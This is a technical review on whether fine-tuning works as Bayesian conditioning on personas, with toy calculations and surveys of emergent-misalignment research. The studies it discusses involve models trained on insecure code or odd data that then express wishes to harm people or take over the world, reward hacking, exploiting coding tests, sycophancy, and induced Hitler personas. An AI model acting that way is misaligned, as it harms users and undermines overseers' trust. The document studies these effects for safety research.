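Suppose fine-tuning multiplies the base probability of each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ by a weight $w(x,y)$ and then rescales. If no weight exceeds some number $M$, we can define a yes-or-no event $O$ that accompanies each answer with probability $w(x,y)/M$. Bayes' rule then gives

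$$p(y\mid x,O)=\frac{p_0(y\mid x)\,w(x,y)/M}{\sum_{y'}p_0(y'\mid x)\,w(x,y')/M}.$$

The $M$ cancels, which leaves the reweighted distribution. For instance, if three answers have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% and weights of 1, 2 and 4, the event's probabilities given those answers are 0.25, 0.5 and 1. Conditioning on the event gives 37.5%, 37.5% and 25%, the same as reweighting. Sampling from the base model and keeping each answer with its event probability would also give this distribution, without any training.

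*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) applies this argument to reinforcement learning. The event is that the output is "optimal", and its probability is $e^{R}$ when $\beta=1$, so the reward $R$ must never be positive. Any bounded reward can meet this condition, because shifting it by a constant doesn't change the optimal policy, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, we subtract 1 from both. With $\beta=0.1$, the event then occurs for every correct answer but only about one in 22,000 wrong answers. If 1% of the base model's answers are correct, conditioning on the event raises their share to 99.6%, the same figure the tilt formula gave.

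The idea comes from the older control-as-inference framework. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, explains that the framework matches exact inference when actions have deterministic effects, as when a model adds a token to its own text. A user's reply is not deterministic, so exact conditioning on a high-reward conversation would change the user's probable lines as well as the model's. The coin that favoured the Assistant's preferred task fits this pattern, though that doesn't show that RL caused it.

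Conversely, conditioning on any event $E$ is a reweighting, because it multiplies each answer's probability by $p(E\mid x,y)/p(E\mid x)$. Any fine-tuned model counts as a reweighted base model (see the section on reweighting), and the reweighting factors are bounded because answers have a maximum length. Every fine-tuned model is therefore also a conditioned base model in this loose sense.

Korbak and colleagues still find the Bayesian view useful, because it separates the choice of a target distribution from the method of approximating it. But they acknowledge that it is little help in choosing settings such as the learning rate. It also doesn't explain why, in one set of experiments, average reward grew roughly with the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model.

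### Restrictions on the latent variable

The claim that fine-tuning is conditioning rules something out only if it restricts the latent variable. It needs three restrictions:

- The base model must have learned the variable in pretraining. The event $O$ fails this test, since we defined it from the reward after the fact.
- The same variable must affect many prompts. If every prompt had its own event, training on medical questions would imply nothing about financial ones.
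- Each value of the variable must keep its likelihoods. A careless writer who becomes more probable must go on writing as carelessly as before.

I will call the account with all three restrictions strict conditioning.

The RL solution meets the loose definition but generally not the strict one, because it also changes how often each kind of writer is right, as in the forum example.

Reweighting also needs a restriction to predict behavior on untrained prompts. Rewards on medical prompts don't determine the weights on financial prompts, so the formula alone makes no prediction there. In the simplest version, the weights on untrained prompts are all 1, so the model's behavior on those prompts doesn't change.

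### A model with two personas

The example below, invented for this report, shows how much these two restricted claims differ. All the calculations from it are also original, not published results.

A base model attributes its answers to a careful persona with probability 0.95 and to a careless one with probability 0.05. The careful persona gives bad medical advice 2% of the time and bad financial advice 2% of the time. For the careless persona, the rates are 60% and 50%. Before training, the model gives bad financial advice at a rate of

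$$0.95\times0.02+0.05\times0.5=4.4\%.$$

Now we fine-tune on a single bad medical answer. That answer is 30 times as likely from the careless persona, so the odds of the careless persona rise from 1:19 to 30:19, a probability of 61%. A second bad answer multiplies the odds by 30 again.

| Bad medical examples | Probability of careless persona | Bad medical advice | Bad financial advice, strict conditioning | Bad financial advice, prompt-by-prompt reweighting |
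|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 4.9% | 4.4% | 4.4% |
| 1 | 61% | 37.5% | 31.4% | 4.4% |
| 2 | 98% | 58.8% | 49.0% | 4.4% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 60.0% | 50.0% | 4.4% |

No real model would change this much after one example. The accounts differ because under strict conditioning the financial rate must rise along with the medical rate, and the base model's personas determine by how much.

### The order of examples

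Strict conditioning makes other predictions, some of which also hold for a learner that only approximates Bayes' rule. Under strict conditioning, for example, the order of the training data makes no difference, because the likelihoods multiply. The careless persona is 0.41 times as likely as the careful one to give a good medical answer, so one bad and one good example leave the financial rate at 21% in either order.

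Gradient descent doesn't have this property. Take one step of size $\eta$ on data set $A$ and then one on $B$. The first step slightly changes the gradient that the second one follows. Sweeney (2026), in *Commutator Memory*, gives the resulting difference between the two orders as

$$\theta_{AB}-\theta_{BA}\approx\eta^2\left(H_Bg_A-H_Ag_B\right),$$

where $g$ is a data set's gradient at the starting weights and $H$ is the matrix that describes how that gradient changes as the weights move. The difference shrinks quickly as the steps get smaller. With AdamW, a common optimizer that keeps a running memory of past gradients, it shrinks only in proportion to $\eta$.

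The size of the difference also depends on how developers arrange the data. By the same approximation, 100 steps on $A$ followed by 100 on $B$ leave an order effect about 100 times as large as 100 alternating pairs of steps. *Fresh in Memory* (2025) reports a trace of this kind. Its probes could identify which fine-tuning stage a piece of data came from, but could not do so when the data was mixed from the start.

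An order effect is weak evidence against conditioning, because we would expect one from any imperfect learner. Order-indifference is also weak evidence for conditioning. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) explains that, by de Finetti's theorem, predictions that ignore the order of examples can always be written as Bayesian updating on some hidden variable. But the theorem doesn't show that the model learned this variable in pretraining.

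### The ceiling

No mixture can give bad answers more often than its worst member does. In the example, the medical rate can approach but not exceed 60%, and the financial rate can't exceed 50%. Reweighting has no such limit, so if every training answer is bad, a model that fits them perfectly gives bad medical advice 100% of the time.

Slow or noisy learning might leave the rate below the ceiling, but wouldn't by itself push it far above. A rate well above the ceiling would mean that training had changed what the personas do. The financial ceiling is more informative than the medical one, because training directly pushes up the medical rate but not the financial rate.

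It is difficult to know which persona is the worst. Suppose the base model also contains a saboteur who always gives bad advice, with a probability of only 0.01%. Each bad example multiplies the saboteur's odds relative to the careless persona by 1/0.6, so after 13 examples the saboteur is the more likely of the two. The rate of bad medical advice would level off near 60% and then climb again. Before training, researchers would need to search for the prompts that produce the highest possible rate in the base model, and use that rate as the ceiling.

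### The straight line

If $s$ is the probability of the careless persona, the medical rate is $m=0.02+0.58s$ and the financial rate is $f=0.02+0.48s$. Eliminating $s$ gives

$$f=0.02+\frac{0.48}{0.58}\,(m-0.02).$$

As training proceeds, the two rates should move along this line, which has a slope of 0.83. The learning rate, the number of examples and the length of training affect how far the two rates move, but not the line itself. The line is therefore a more useful test of an imperfect learner than order-indifference is.

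The prediction of a straight path assumes that there are only two personas. With more, the pair of rates can lie anywhere inside the polygon whose corners are the personas' own rates, and its path during training may bend, as it would sharply if the saboteur were included.

*Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues, 2026) reports straight-line relationships between rates in trained and untrained domains, but only after a probit transform. The transform replaces each rate with the point on a standard bell curve that has that share of the area to its left, which stretches out rates near 0% and 100%. These results don't rule out a straight line in raw probability. In the two-persona example, a probit line through the same end points stays within one percentage point of the raw line.

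Researchers need domains where the careless persona's rates are very different to tell the two shapes apart. Suppose the careful persona's rate is 2% in both domains, and the careless persona's is 98% in the first and 30% in the second. When the rate in the first domain reaches 50%, the rate in the second is 16% on the raw line and 10% on the probit line.

The slope may be a better test than the shape. Under strict conditioning with two personas, the slope depends only on the personas' fixed rates, so it shouldn't change when developers restrict training to certain layers. Mukherjee and colleagues found that it often did change for unsafe advice.

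### Equal evidence in a prompt

Under Bayes' rule, evidence has the same effect whether it appears in training data or in a prompt. If a base model is given a transcript in which the speaker has already given one bad medical answer, its rate of bad financial advice should also rise to 31%. One example in training and another in the prompt should raise the rate to 49%.

An imperfect learner would make the numbers here much less precise. The learning rate and the number of passes over the data change how much one training example counts. Learning from a prompt is imperfect too. In Bigelow and colleagues' equation, each additional example in a prompt adds less than the one before. Falck and colleagues tested another requirement of Bayesian prediction, that a model's forecast shouldn't change on average when the model first generates more data and adds them to the prompt. Models of that time,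 including Llama 2 and GPT-4, violated this requirement in some settings.

Comparing the relative strengths of examples avoids much of this. Suppose the careless persona is twice as likely as a careful one to give a slightly sloppy medical answer, and about 32 times as likely to give a bad one. Five sloppy answers then multiply the odds of the careless persona by 32, about as much as one bad answer. If it takes about five sloppy answers to match one bad answer in a prompt, it should also take about five in fine-tuning, whatever the learning rate. The discount on later examples complicates the count, but researchers can first estimate it from a series of identical examples.

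### Spread through shared weights

The last column of the table underestimates how far the effects of reweighting can spread, because it treats every prompt separately, while a network uses the same weights for all of them. Training on a medical answer also changes the financial answers, by an amount that depends on how similar the gradients of the two answers are, as the kernel formula describes. Reweighting can therefore spread from medicine to finance without any inference about a speaker.

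The two explanations overlap more than this suggests. Suppose the two-persona model has one adjustable number, $\lambda$, the log odds of the careless persona. For a bad medical answer, the gradient of the log-likelihood is

$$\frac{\partial\log m}{\partial\lambda}=p(\text{careless}\mid\text{bad answer})-p(\text{careless})=0.61-0.05=0.56.$$

A gradient step moves $\lambda$ in the same direction as Bayes' rule would, though usually by a different amount. The medical and financial answers have similar gradients here because both depend on $\lambda$. So if a network has learned a persona variable, it may condition through gradient similarity.

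However, gradient descent doesn't have to keep the personas' habits fixed. If the log odds of bad medical advice within each persona are adjustable too, their gradients are 0.24 for the careless persona and 0.38 for the careful one. One step of size 1 on these two numbers and on the log odds of the careless persona raises the medical rate to 8.2% and the financial rate to 6.1%. Strict conditioning that reached the same medical rate would put the financial rate at 7.1%. The financial rate is lower here because part of the rise in the medical rate came from changing how each persona gives medical advice, which didn't affect financial advice.

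Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, calls the two explanations "inference" and "accumulation" and lists three points on which their predictions differ. One is whether the link between narrow training and broad behaviour exists before training starts. This seems a poor test, because the base model's gradients also exist by then. Another is whether the effect survives when researchers hold out a particular set of directions. Holding them out would also block accumulation if the shared gradients ran through those directions.

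The third point, which is more promising, concerns what happens when a fixed number of bad examples covers more domains. Consider four personas. One is careful in every domain and has a prior probability of 0.85. The other three have a prior probability of 0.05 each: one is bad only at medicine, one only at finance, and one at everything. A persona gives bad advice 50% of the time in domains where it is bad and 2% of the time elsewhere. Two bad medical examples raise the rate of bad legal advice from 4.4% to 26%, because the persona that is bad only at medicine and the one that is bad at everything are equally likely to produce them. Two bad financial examples have the same effect. One of each raises the rate to 45%, because the persona that is bad at everything is much more likely than the others to produce both.

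If gradients stay constant and every example pushes equally, the mixed set should instead have an effect midway between those of the two pure sets. In practice, examples of one kind push less as the model learns that kind of answer, so a varied set can have a larger effect for this reason alone. Researchers would need to match the total push before counting a larger effect as evidence of inference.

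### Making relevance and similarity disagree

A decisive test needs examples for which evidential relevance and gradient similarity predict different outcomes. The table below lists four kinds of training example for the two-persona model. The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the careless persona is to produce the example than the other persona. The similarity values are invented.

| Training example | Likelihood ratio | Gradient similarity to bad financial advice | Bad financial advice if relevance decides | If similarity decides |
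|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad medical answer to an ordinary question | 30 | high | 31% | rises |
| The same answer to a request for an example of bad advice | 1 | high | 4.4% | rises |
| A boast about never checking facts | 30 | near zero | 31% | about 4.4% |
| A polite greeting | 1 | near zero | 4.4% | about 4.4% |

The two accounts predict different results only in the middle two rows. The first and last rows are controls to check that the training works and that it doesn't simply disturb the model.

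To fill in such a table for a real model, researchers would calculate the gradient of the log probability of each training answer and each test answer, and take the dot product of each training gradient with each test gradient. They would estimate relevance by putting each training example into the base model's prompt and measuring how much the log odds of the test behaviour change. They would then choose the pairs on which the two measures disagree most, fine-tune a separate copy of the model on each kind of example, and see which measure better predicts the change in the test behaviour. The copies should fit their training data equally well, so that researchers don't mistake a difference in how much the copies learned for a difference in how far that learning spread.

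Calculus guarantees that gradient similarity correctly predicts the effect of one very small step of plain gradient descent. If an example has no evidential relevance to the test behaviour but its gradient still raises that behaviour, strict conditioning does not describe that step correctly. It is an open question what happens over a full training run, when the gradients change.

Nadaf's measurements suggest that such disagreements are easy to find. In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the first training step on insecure code pushed the model towards misaligned answers on unrelated questions. The first step on identical code, presented as educational, pushed it only about 7% less. If the code is informative about its author because of the intent behind it, relevance should differ far more than that. The first step on harmless chat aligned with the misaligned answers even more closely than the step on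 insecure code. However, much of the overlap may have little to do with misalignment, because Nadaf compared fixed pairs of answers, and any step based on real text favoured the misaligned ones.

Activation measurements are less useful for distinguishing conditioning from reweighting. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) that narrow fine-tuning shifted activations in overlapping ways on training and evaluation prompts. A shared persona variable would produce that overlap, but shared weights would produce it even without such a variable.

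The weakest step in the procedure is the estimate of relevance, because language models are imperfect at inference from prompts. Researchers could avoid it by pretraining a small model on text from invented writers whose habits they set themselves, since they would then know every likelihood ratio from the corpus. They could also pretrain a second model on a corpus that differs only in making the boast about never checking facts 30 times as common among the careful writers as among the careless ones. If fine-tuning acts as strict conditioning, training both models on the boast should raise the rate of bad financial advice to 31% in the first model and lower it to 2.1% in the second. Overlap in wording couldn't explain opposite results, because the boast and the financial answers use the same words in both cases.

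## Does training spread along the associations learned in pretraining?

If fine-tuning works by inference about a speaker, training one behaviour should also bring out other behaviours that the same kind of speaker shows in the pretraining text. Researchers have looked for this effect by fine-tuning models on odd data, such as insecure code, old names for birds and harmless facts about Hitler. The previous section proposed testing evidential relevance against gradient similarity, but few of these experiments do so, so many of the results fit both explanations.

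### Insecure code and its controls

Betley and colleagues first reported emergent misalignment in 2025. They fine-tuned models to answer simple coding requests with insecure code, then asked them open-ended questions unrelated to programming. Some answers expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world. Models trained on similar requests with secure code did not answer this way. In another control, the training data had users ask for insecure code for educational purposes, and the resulting models showed far less misalignment outside coding.

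*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) repeated the comparison of insecure and secure code on four models. Costa and Vicente asked each version eight open-ended questions, 30 times each, and GPT-4o rated the alignment of the answers from 0 to 100.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
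| Qwen3-235B | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

The result is clearer in the GPT models, because training on secure code didn't lower their scores. It did lower the Qwen models' scores, and many of their answers became incoherent after training on either kind of code, so fine-tuning on any code probably caused part of their decline. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, largely avoided this problem by using new, narrowly harmful datasets. Their models' answers were 99% coherent, compared with 67% in earlier work, and emergent misalignment appeared even in a model with 0.5 billion parameters. The measured rates still depend on the test, and *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* reports that longer evaluation prompts change them substantially in two Qwen models.

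The educational control fits the persona explanation well, since writing insecure code on request doesn't suggest malice. Vetter and colleagues also found recurring stories about villains and domination among the web documents that most activate the features behind misalignment. However, the explanation came after the result, and Turner and colleagues report that experts surveyed before publication found the effect highly unexpected.

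### Bird names and recorder solos

The "weird generalization" experiments of 2025 used harmless data. In one, researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds, and it then stated that the United States has 38 states, which was true only from 1876 to 1889. Marks and colleagues explain that the training raised the probability of an Assistant who lives in the nineteenth century. The hidden variable here is a date more than a character, which fits the broad version of the conditioning account, where the model infers a whole situation. But nineteenth-century texts also share vocabulary and style, so their gradients may overlap.

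In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on answers that express unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, and the model became misaligned on unrelated questions. Training on popular tastes had no such effect. Their explanation is that the model still "perceives" malign intent in the unpopular answers.

I find this the least convincing use of the persona idea, because nobody would have guessed that people with odd musical tastes are malicious. Pretraining text may still portray them that way. One could check by putting the answers about taste into a base model's prompt and measuring whether malicious continuations become more likely.

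### The same answers under a different request

Tan and colleagues also found a way to change what the model learns from the training answers without changing the answers themselves. In *inoculation prompting*, developers add a system prompt during training that asks for the unwanted trait, then omit the prompt when they use the model.

In the simplest experiment, every training answer was in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompt included "You always speak in Spanish", the tuned model later answered in English, often in capitals. When the instruction was to use capitals, the model later answered in Spanish without capitals. The method also worked on three data sets that cause emergent misalignment, including the one about tastes. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts greatly reduced misalignment on ordinary prompts.

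The request has to describe the trait. For insecure code, a prompt that said the model's code often has subtle errors worked, but a closely matched prompt that didn't mention errors failed, as did a meaningless string. An account based on evidence predicts this, because a malicious answer to a system prompt that asks for malice is little evidence of how the Assistant behaves otherwise.

The reweighting account makes the same prediction, though. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) compares the reward implied by the training answers under a neutral prompt $C_0$ and under a prompt $C_s$ that asks for the trait. With $q$ as the distribution of training answers, the implied reward under $C_s$ is

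$$\beta\log\frac{q(y\mid x)}{p_0(y\mid x,C_s)}=\beta\log\frac{q(y\mid x)}{p_0(y\mid x,C_0)}-\beta\log\frac{p_0(y\mid x,C_s)}{p_0(y\mid x,C_0)},$$

up to a term that is the same for every answer. The last term is how much the request alone raises the answer's probability. Suppose a model answers in Spanish 1% of the time by default and 95% of the time on request, and every training answer is in Spanish. With $\beta=1$, the implied reward for Spanish is $\log(1/0.01)=4.6$ without the request and $\log(1/0.95)=0.05$ with it. There is almost nothing left to learn about Spanish, while the capitals still need explaining.

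Wichers and colleagues (2025) tested a model of this kind in a concurrent paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*. They trained on answers that were both playful and brief. When the training prompt asked for brevity, the tuned model kept nearly all the playfulness and almost none of the brevity. Training's effect on a trait was predictable from how strongly the prompt brought out that trait before training. If the prompt brought out more of the trait than the training answers contained, training could reduce it.

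An experiment with invented names tests associations more directly. Tan and colleagues first taught Qwen2.5-7B to answer in capitals as Alice and in Spanish as Bob. They then trained it on Spanish answers in capitals, with either "You are Alice" or "You are Bob" as the system prompt. "You are Bob" reduced how much the model learned to answer in Spanish about as much as a direct request for Spanish did. "You are Alice" had a weaker effect on capitals. So a learned association can control what training teaches, but not reliably. The association in this experiment came from an earlier round of fine-tuning rather than from pretraining.

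#### What brings the trait back

The inoculated trait remains in the model. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) studied three methods: inoculation, mixing in harmless data, and later training on good answers. After each, a model could look aligned in standard tests but still show broad misalignment when prompts resembled the training context. A Bayesian learner might do the same, since such a prompt is evidence that it is back in the training situation.

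But that reading requires the model to respond to the prompt's meaning, and the evidence that it does is weak. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) trained models with an invented token for a quarantined environment. Prompts that negated the inoculation instruction often still produced misaligned answers, although the effect's strength varied widely between runs. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) found the most leakage from prompts that shared the inoculation prompt's structure without asking for the trait. In one of its experiments, the inoculation prompt produced a score of 91 out of 100 for writing in capitals, while other requests for capitals, which mean nearly the same thing, scored only 14.

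#### Distance from the default persona

In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined how the training prompt affects the spread of four behaviours: mentioning goblins, reasoning concisely, sycophancy and exploiting flaws in coding tests. They trained 120 models, using 15 system prompts per behaviour on each of two base models. They defined narrowness as the rate of the behaviour under the training prompt minus its average rate under other prompts. A model that mentions goblins in every answer under its training prompt and in an average of 40% of answers under other prompts has a narrowness of 60 points.

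Before training, the researchers measured how far each prompt moved the model's activations from their default. Learning tended to be narrower under prompts that moved the activations farther, with average correlations of 0.72 in Qwen3-4B and 0.59 in Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers also changed the distance directly by training a model to respond to a "playful" prompt as it would with no system prompt. What the model later learned under the playful prompt spread further, with narrowness falling from 26.0 to 5.6 points for sycophancy and from 61.9 to 51.3 for goblins.

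Zhao and colleagues conclude that a default persona influences all the others. But they measured distance by the similarity between activations, and similar activations also make weight updates carry over from one prompt to another. Their control was not entirely clean either, because aligning an "echo" prompt with an "amnesiac" one hardly changed the distance, yet narrowness for sycophancy still fell to 16.9.

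### One line across five models

Of the researchers discussed here, Mukherjee and colleagues measured in the most detail how far behaviour spreads. They trained five instruction-tuned models on unsafe advice about either medicine or extreme sports, then tested them on the other subject and on cooking, cybersecurity, DIY and social advice. They also trained models to be sycophantic about legal or medical matters and tested them on other subjects. The models had 7 to 14 billion parameters, and one, Falcon Mamba, is not a transformer.

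For each pair of subjects, they fitted the line

$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{out}})=a+b\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{in}}),$$

where $p_{\text{in}}$ is the rate of the behaviour on the training subject, $p_{\text{out}}$ is the rate on another subject, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the probit transform. The slope $b$ is how quickly the behaviour spreads. All 14 of the main pairs had an $R^2$ of at least 0.9 when the researchers pooled the five models, so one line described most of the variation across models and training settings.

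A harder test was to fit the line to four models and predict the fifth. The median $R^2$ was 0.67 for unsafe advice and 0.94 for sycophancy, where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always predicting the held-out model's average. Seven of the 50 scores for unsafe advice were negative, meaning the predictions were worse than that average. The typical error was about 10 percentage points for both behaviours. OLMo-3 was the worst exception, with a slope of 0.16 from sports to medicine, compared with 0.39 to 0.66 for the other models.

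The rates depended heavily on the judge's rules. On the same 547,156 answers about medicine and DIY, the judge classed 25.4% as unsafe under the researchers' own rules and 4.3% as misaligned under those of Betley and colleagues. The pattern changed little, with both sets of rules giving roughly straight probit lines.

#### Training only some of the layers

Changing the learning rate over six orders of magnitude or changing the length of training mostly moved models along the line. Weight decay and low-rank updates, which restrict how the weights change, altered the slope by at most 0.13 in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. In these experiments, using such settings to reduce the spread also reduced what the model learned about the training subject.

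Restricting training to three consecutive layers did change the slope. From medicine to DIY, it was 0.63 when only the first three layers were trained and 0.37 when only the last three were. If both kinds of model started at 50% unsafe answers on each subject, then by the time the medical rate reached 84%, the DIY rate would be about 74% with the first three layers trained and 64% with the last three. Training the last three layers gave the lower slope in all ten pairs of subjects for unsafe advice, and in 48 of 50 comparisons within single models.

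Comparing slopes alone could miss a difference in starting point, so Mukherjee and colleagues also compared runs with nearly equal rates of unsafe answers on the training subject. Across 1,450 comparisons, training the last layers lowered the rate on other subjects by a median of 2 points. Among runs that gave unsafe answers at least half the time on the training subject, the median reduction was 28 points. Late-layer training therefore limits the spread mainly once a model has learned the behaviour well.

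Sycophancy, by contrast, spread almost one for one to other subjects, whichever layers the researchers trained. The format of the sycophancy prompts may explain some of this. In the published examples, a user gives a name and states a mistaken belief, and a model could learn to agree whenever a prompt has that format, whatever the subject.

The team also steered the Qwen model toward unsafe answers by adding a vector at one layer at a time. Steering was strongest in the middle layers, and the slope showed no consistent trend with depth. How easily a layer can be steered toward unsafe advice therefore doesn't explain why training early layers makes that advice spread further.

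#### Comparison with a persona mixture

A pure mixture of fixed personas accounts for some of these findings and not others.

| Finding | Prediction of a pure persona mixture |
|---|---|
| Learning rate and training length move a model along one line | Yes, if two personas dominate |
| Five models share roughly the same line | Only if their personas have similar habits |
| Sycophancy spreads almost one for one | Possible, if a sycophant flatters equally on every subject |
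| Late layers give a lower slope for unsafe advice | No, because the personas' own rates set the slope |
| Steering doesn't reproduce the effect of depth | No prediction without a claim about where the persona variable is |

The shared line is weak evidence for personas, because Miller and colleagues found similar lines in 2021 for the accuracy of classifiers, which have no speaker to infer. The effect of depth may be just as general. When Mukherjee and colleagues trained Qwen on questions about Wikipedia passages and tested it on other kinds of text and in other languages, earlier layers again gave steeper slopes, although the task involved no change of persona.

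A defender of the conditioning account could reply that early layers infer the speaker and late layers only carry out the speaker's habits, so training the last layers would have to change those habits. That may be right, but then fine-tuning can change $p(y\mid x,c)$, which contradicts the strict account.

### The same evidence in a prompt

In 2026, Berczi, Kim and colleagues tested whether examples have the same effect in a prompt as in training, using data from the weird-generalization experiments. They prompted Llama 3.3 70B with questions and answers containing harmless facts about Hitler's life, such as his birthplace or his taste in music, without naming him. With about six facts, the model answered half of the questions about its identity as Hitler would. With about ten, its alignment score on five unrelated questions dropped from 92 to 53. On a broader set of 38 questions, the score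 fell from 91 to 74.

Bigelow and colleagues' equation, in which evidence adds up in log odds, fitted the rise well. Prompts also produced the personas of American presidents and of the Terminator, who is a killer in the film set in 1984 and a protector in the one set in 1995. GPT-4.1 gave evil answers 44% of the time after a single example from 1984, although it had been harder than Llama to turn into Hitler.

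But putting up to 90 examples about German cities, Israeli dishes or bird names in a prompt produced essentially no change of persona, although fine-tuning on the same data sets had produced broad changes in the original experiments. Berczi and colleagues suggest that a prompt works only if pretraining supplied a coherent and familiar persona. This suggestion doesn't explain why fine-tuning succeeded. If training on bird names works by selecting a nineteenth-century speaker, that speaker must already be in the model, and the same names in a prompt should select it too.

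The account might still hold if repeated evidence counts for less. With $\alpha=0.5$ in Bigelow and colleagues' equation, 90 examples count for only about 9.5 times as much as one, and fine-tuning can go over its examples repeatedly. A good test would measure the small changes in log odds after each bird name, since a model can move toward the nineteenth century long before its answers show it.

Berczi and colleagues also tried to reverse the effects of fine-tuning with a prompt containing examples of ordinary AI answers. They first trained GPT-4.1 on 90 facts about Hitler. After two passes through the training data, the model identified as Hitler 71% of the time, and the examples recovered 68% of the lost alignment. After five passes, it identified as Hitler 99% of the time, and the examples recovered 14%. They describe the later persona as having "crystallised".

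Most of this difference would arise if the examples changed both models' log odds by the same amount. If alignment recovers in proportion to identity, the examples lowered the first model's rate from 71% to about 23%, a change of −2.1 in log odds. The same change would lower the second model's rate only from 99% to 92%, a recovery of 7%. The observed recovery was somewhat larger, at 14%. The later persona started further from even odds, which could explain why it recovered less even if it was no more rigid.

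Other results fit the association account less well. Four or eight ordinary AI answers at first made some of the tuned models more likely to identify as Hitler, presumably because the question-and-answer format resembled the training data. In a model that identified as Hitler only when a special tag appeared, ordinary answers with the tag lowered the rate from 60% to 0%, while ordinary answers without it raised the rate to 72%. The 12-point rise could be chance, since each condition had about 100 answers.

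### Whether the personas stay the same

Under strict conditioning, each persona keeps its habits. Costa and Vicente tested something close to this by asking models to answer a questionnaire about moral values as each of 100 people, such as a tour guide who specializes in Himalayan plants. If fine-tuning had changed only which persona the Assistant is, the tour guide's answers should have stayed roughly the same.

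Training on insecure code raised the share of answers in which GPT-4o chose one of the two ends of the six-point scale from 19% to 73%. Repeated answers to the same question in the same role also became less consistent in all four models. The models retained their general knowledge, and GPT-4o still followed a similar answer format perfectly in a task without roles. Costa and Vicente conclude that the training partly damages the model's ability to tell characters apart, which they call persona-model collapse.

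Part of the result could still come from models mixing kind and cruel versions of a role. A prompt that names a tour guide doesn't specify which version to play, and a model that switches between the two would give inconsistent and more extreme answers. But the original models rated care and fairness low when they played openly toxic characters. The models trained on insecure code rated both high when they answered without a role, so they don't resemble those characters.

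The control is harder for strict conditioning to explain, because writing good code is almost no evidence of what a tour guide thinks of authority. After training on *secure* code, GPT-4o chose the ends of the scale in 48% of answers, and consistency fell by 60% on average across the four models, compared with 75% for insecure code.

Ordinary post-training also changes personas unevenly. In *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how much a stated attribute, such as age or appetite for risk, shifts a model's choice between two answers. Supervised fine-tuning of OLMo-3 strengthened these shifts in 157 of 171 combinations of attribute and task, but weakened the effect of gender in all three tasks. These changes are compatible with the theory of persona selection, which allows post-training to refine characters. As *Characterizing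 the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) points out, the theory also doesn't predict how coherent the resulting character will be.

### Narrow solutions that training tends to miss

A model trained on bad medical advice could fit its training data by giving bad advice only about medicine. Soligo and colleagues could reach this narrow solution only by adding a penalty (see the section on directions). Zhang and colleagues tried 29 learning schedules on one model and one subject. None improved behaviour outside that subject without raising the training loss.

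On the persona account, training on bad medical advice can make a model careless about everything, and good financial advice can counteract this. Suppose a base model assigns a probability of 5% to a speaker who is careless about everything and 0.1% to one who is careless only about medicine. If both give bad medical advice equally often, no amount of it will change the 50 to 1 ratio between them. But if the generally careless speaker gives good financial advice half the time and the other speaker 98% of the time, six good financial answers will make the two about equally likely.

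Other accounts can explain why the broad solution is easier. The pretrained network may have a direction that changes advice on every subject at once, so a small change to the weights is enough, whereas the narrow solution also needs a way to detect medical questions. Soligo and colleagues' finding doesn't establish whether that direction represents a person.

Penalties have had varying success at keeping learning narrow. Zhao and colleagues added a KL penalty to preserve the model's default persona while RL trained it under another prompt. Reward hacking fell from 42–55% to at most 0.2% under every prompt they tested, and the model kept its gains in accuracy. Nadaf describes two gentler penalties on persona features that failed because training produced misalignment in another way. Removing a whole set of persona directions worked better, and the misalignment had not returned after a second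 pass through the data. This is fairly good evidence that training normally uses those directions, but the result would be the same whether it uses them for inference or only because the gradients overlap there.

### Explanations without a persona

Li and colleagues found that misaligned models are most harmful on prompts similar to their training data. They argue that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalization. On their view, the model carries its training answers over to similar prompts rather than becoming an evil character, and the effect weakens as prompts become less similar to the training data.

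Their best evidence against an evil persona is a comparison with prompting. They made four models harmful in three separate ways: fine-tuning them on insecure code, telling them to be evil, and showing them eight evil answers. After fine-tuning, harmfulness fell with distance from the training data in all four models, with an average correlation of −0.75. The average correlation was −0.08 after the instruction and +0.43 after the eight answers.

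The averages overstate the contrast. With the evil instruction, the correlation ranged from −0.66 in Olmo 3.1 to +0.69 in Gemma 3, and Olmo's figure was about the same as after fine-tuning. The eight evil answers were also replies to general questions, not insecure code, so the prompt and the training data gave the models different evidence. Afonin and colleagues have reported that narrow examples in a prompt can also produce broad misalignment.

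The effect of format is harder for the persona account to explain. Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as computer code and insecure code as advice, keeping the content the same. The code versions produced much less misalignment, and changing the format lowered the effect by 52.5% on average. Under the persona account, dangerous medical advice should reveal about the same intent in either format. If learning spreads by similarity, training on advice should spread further than training on code, because the test questions are also conversational.

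Similarity alone does not easily explain the educational control or inoculation, where nearly the same code leads to different results. A similarity theory could account for this, because the request changes the activations as well as the meaning, but it would have to predict the size of the difference. Distance also failed to predict the effect of Li and colleagues' small changes to prompts.

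## Does fine-tuning bring out abilities or teach them?

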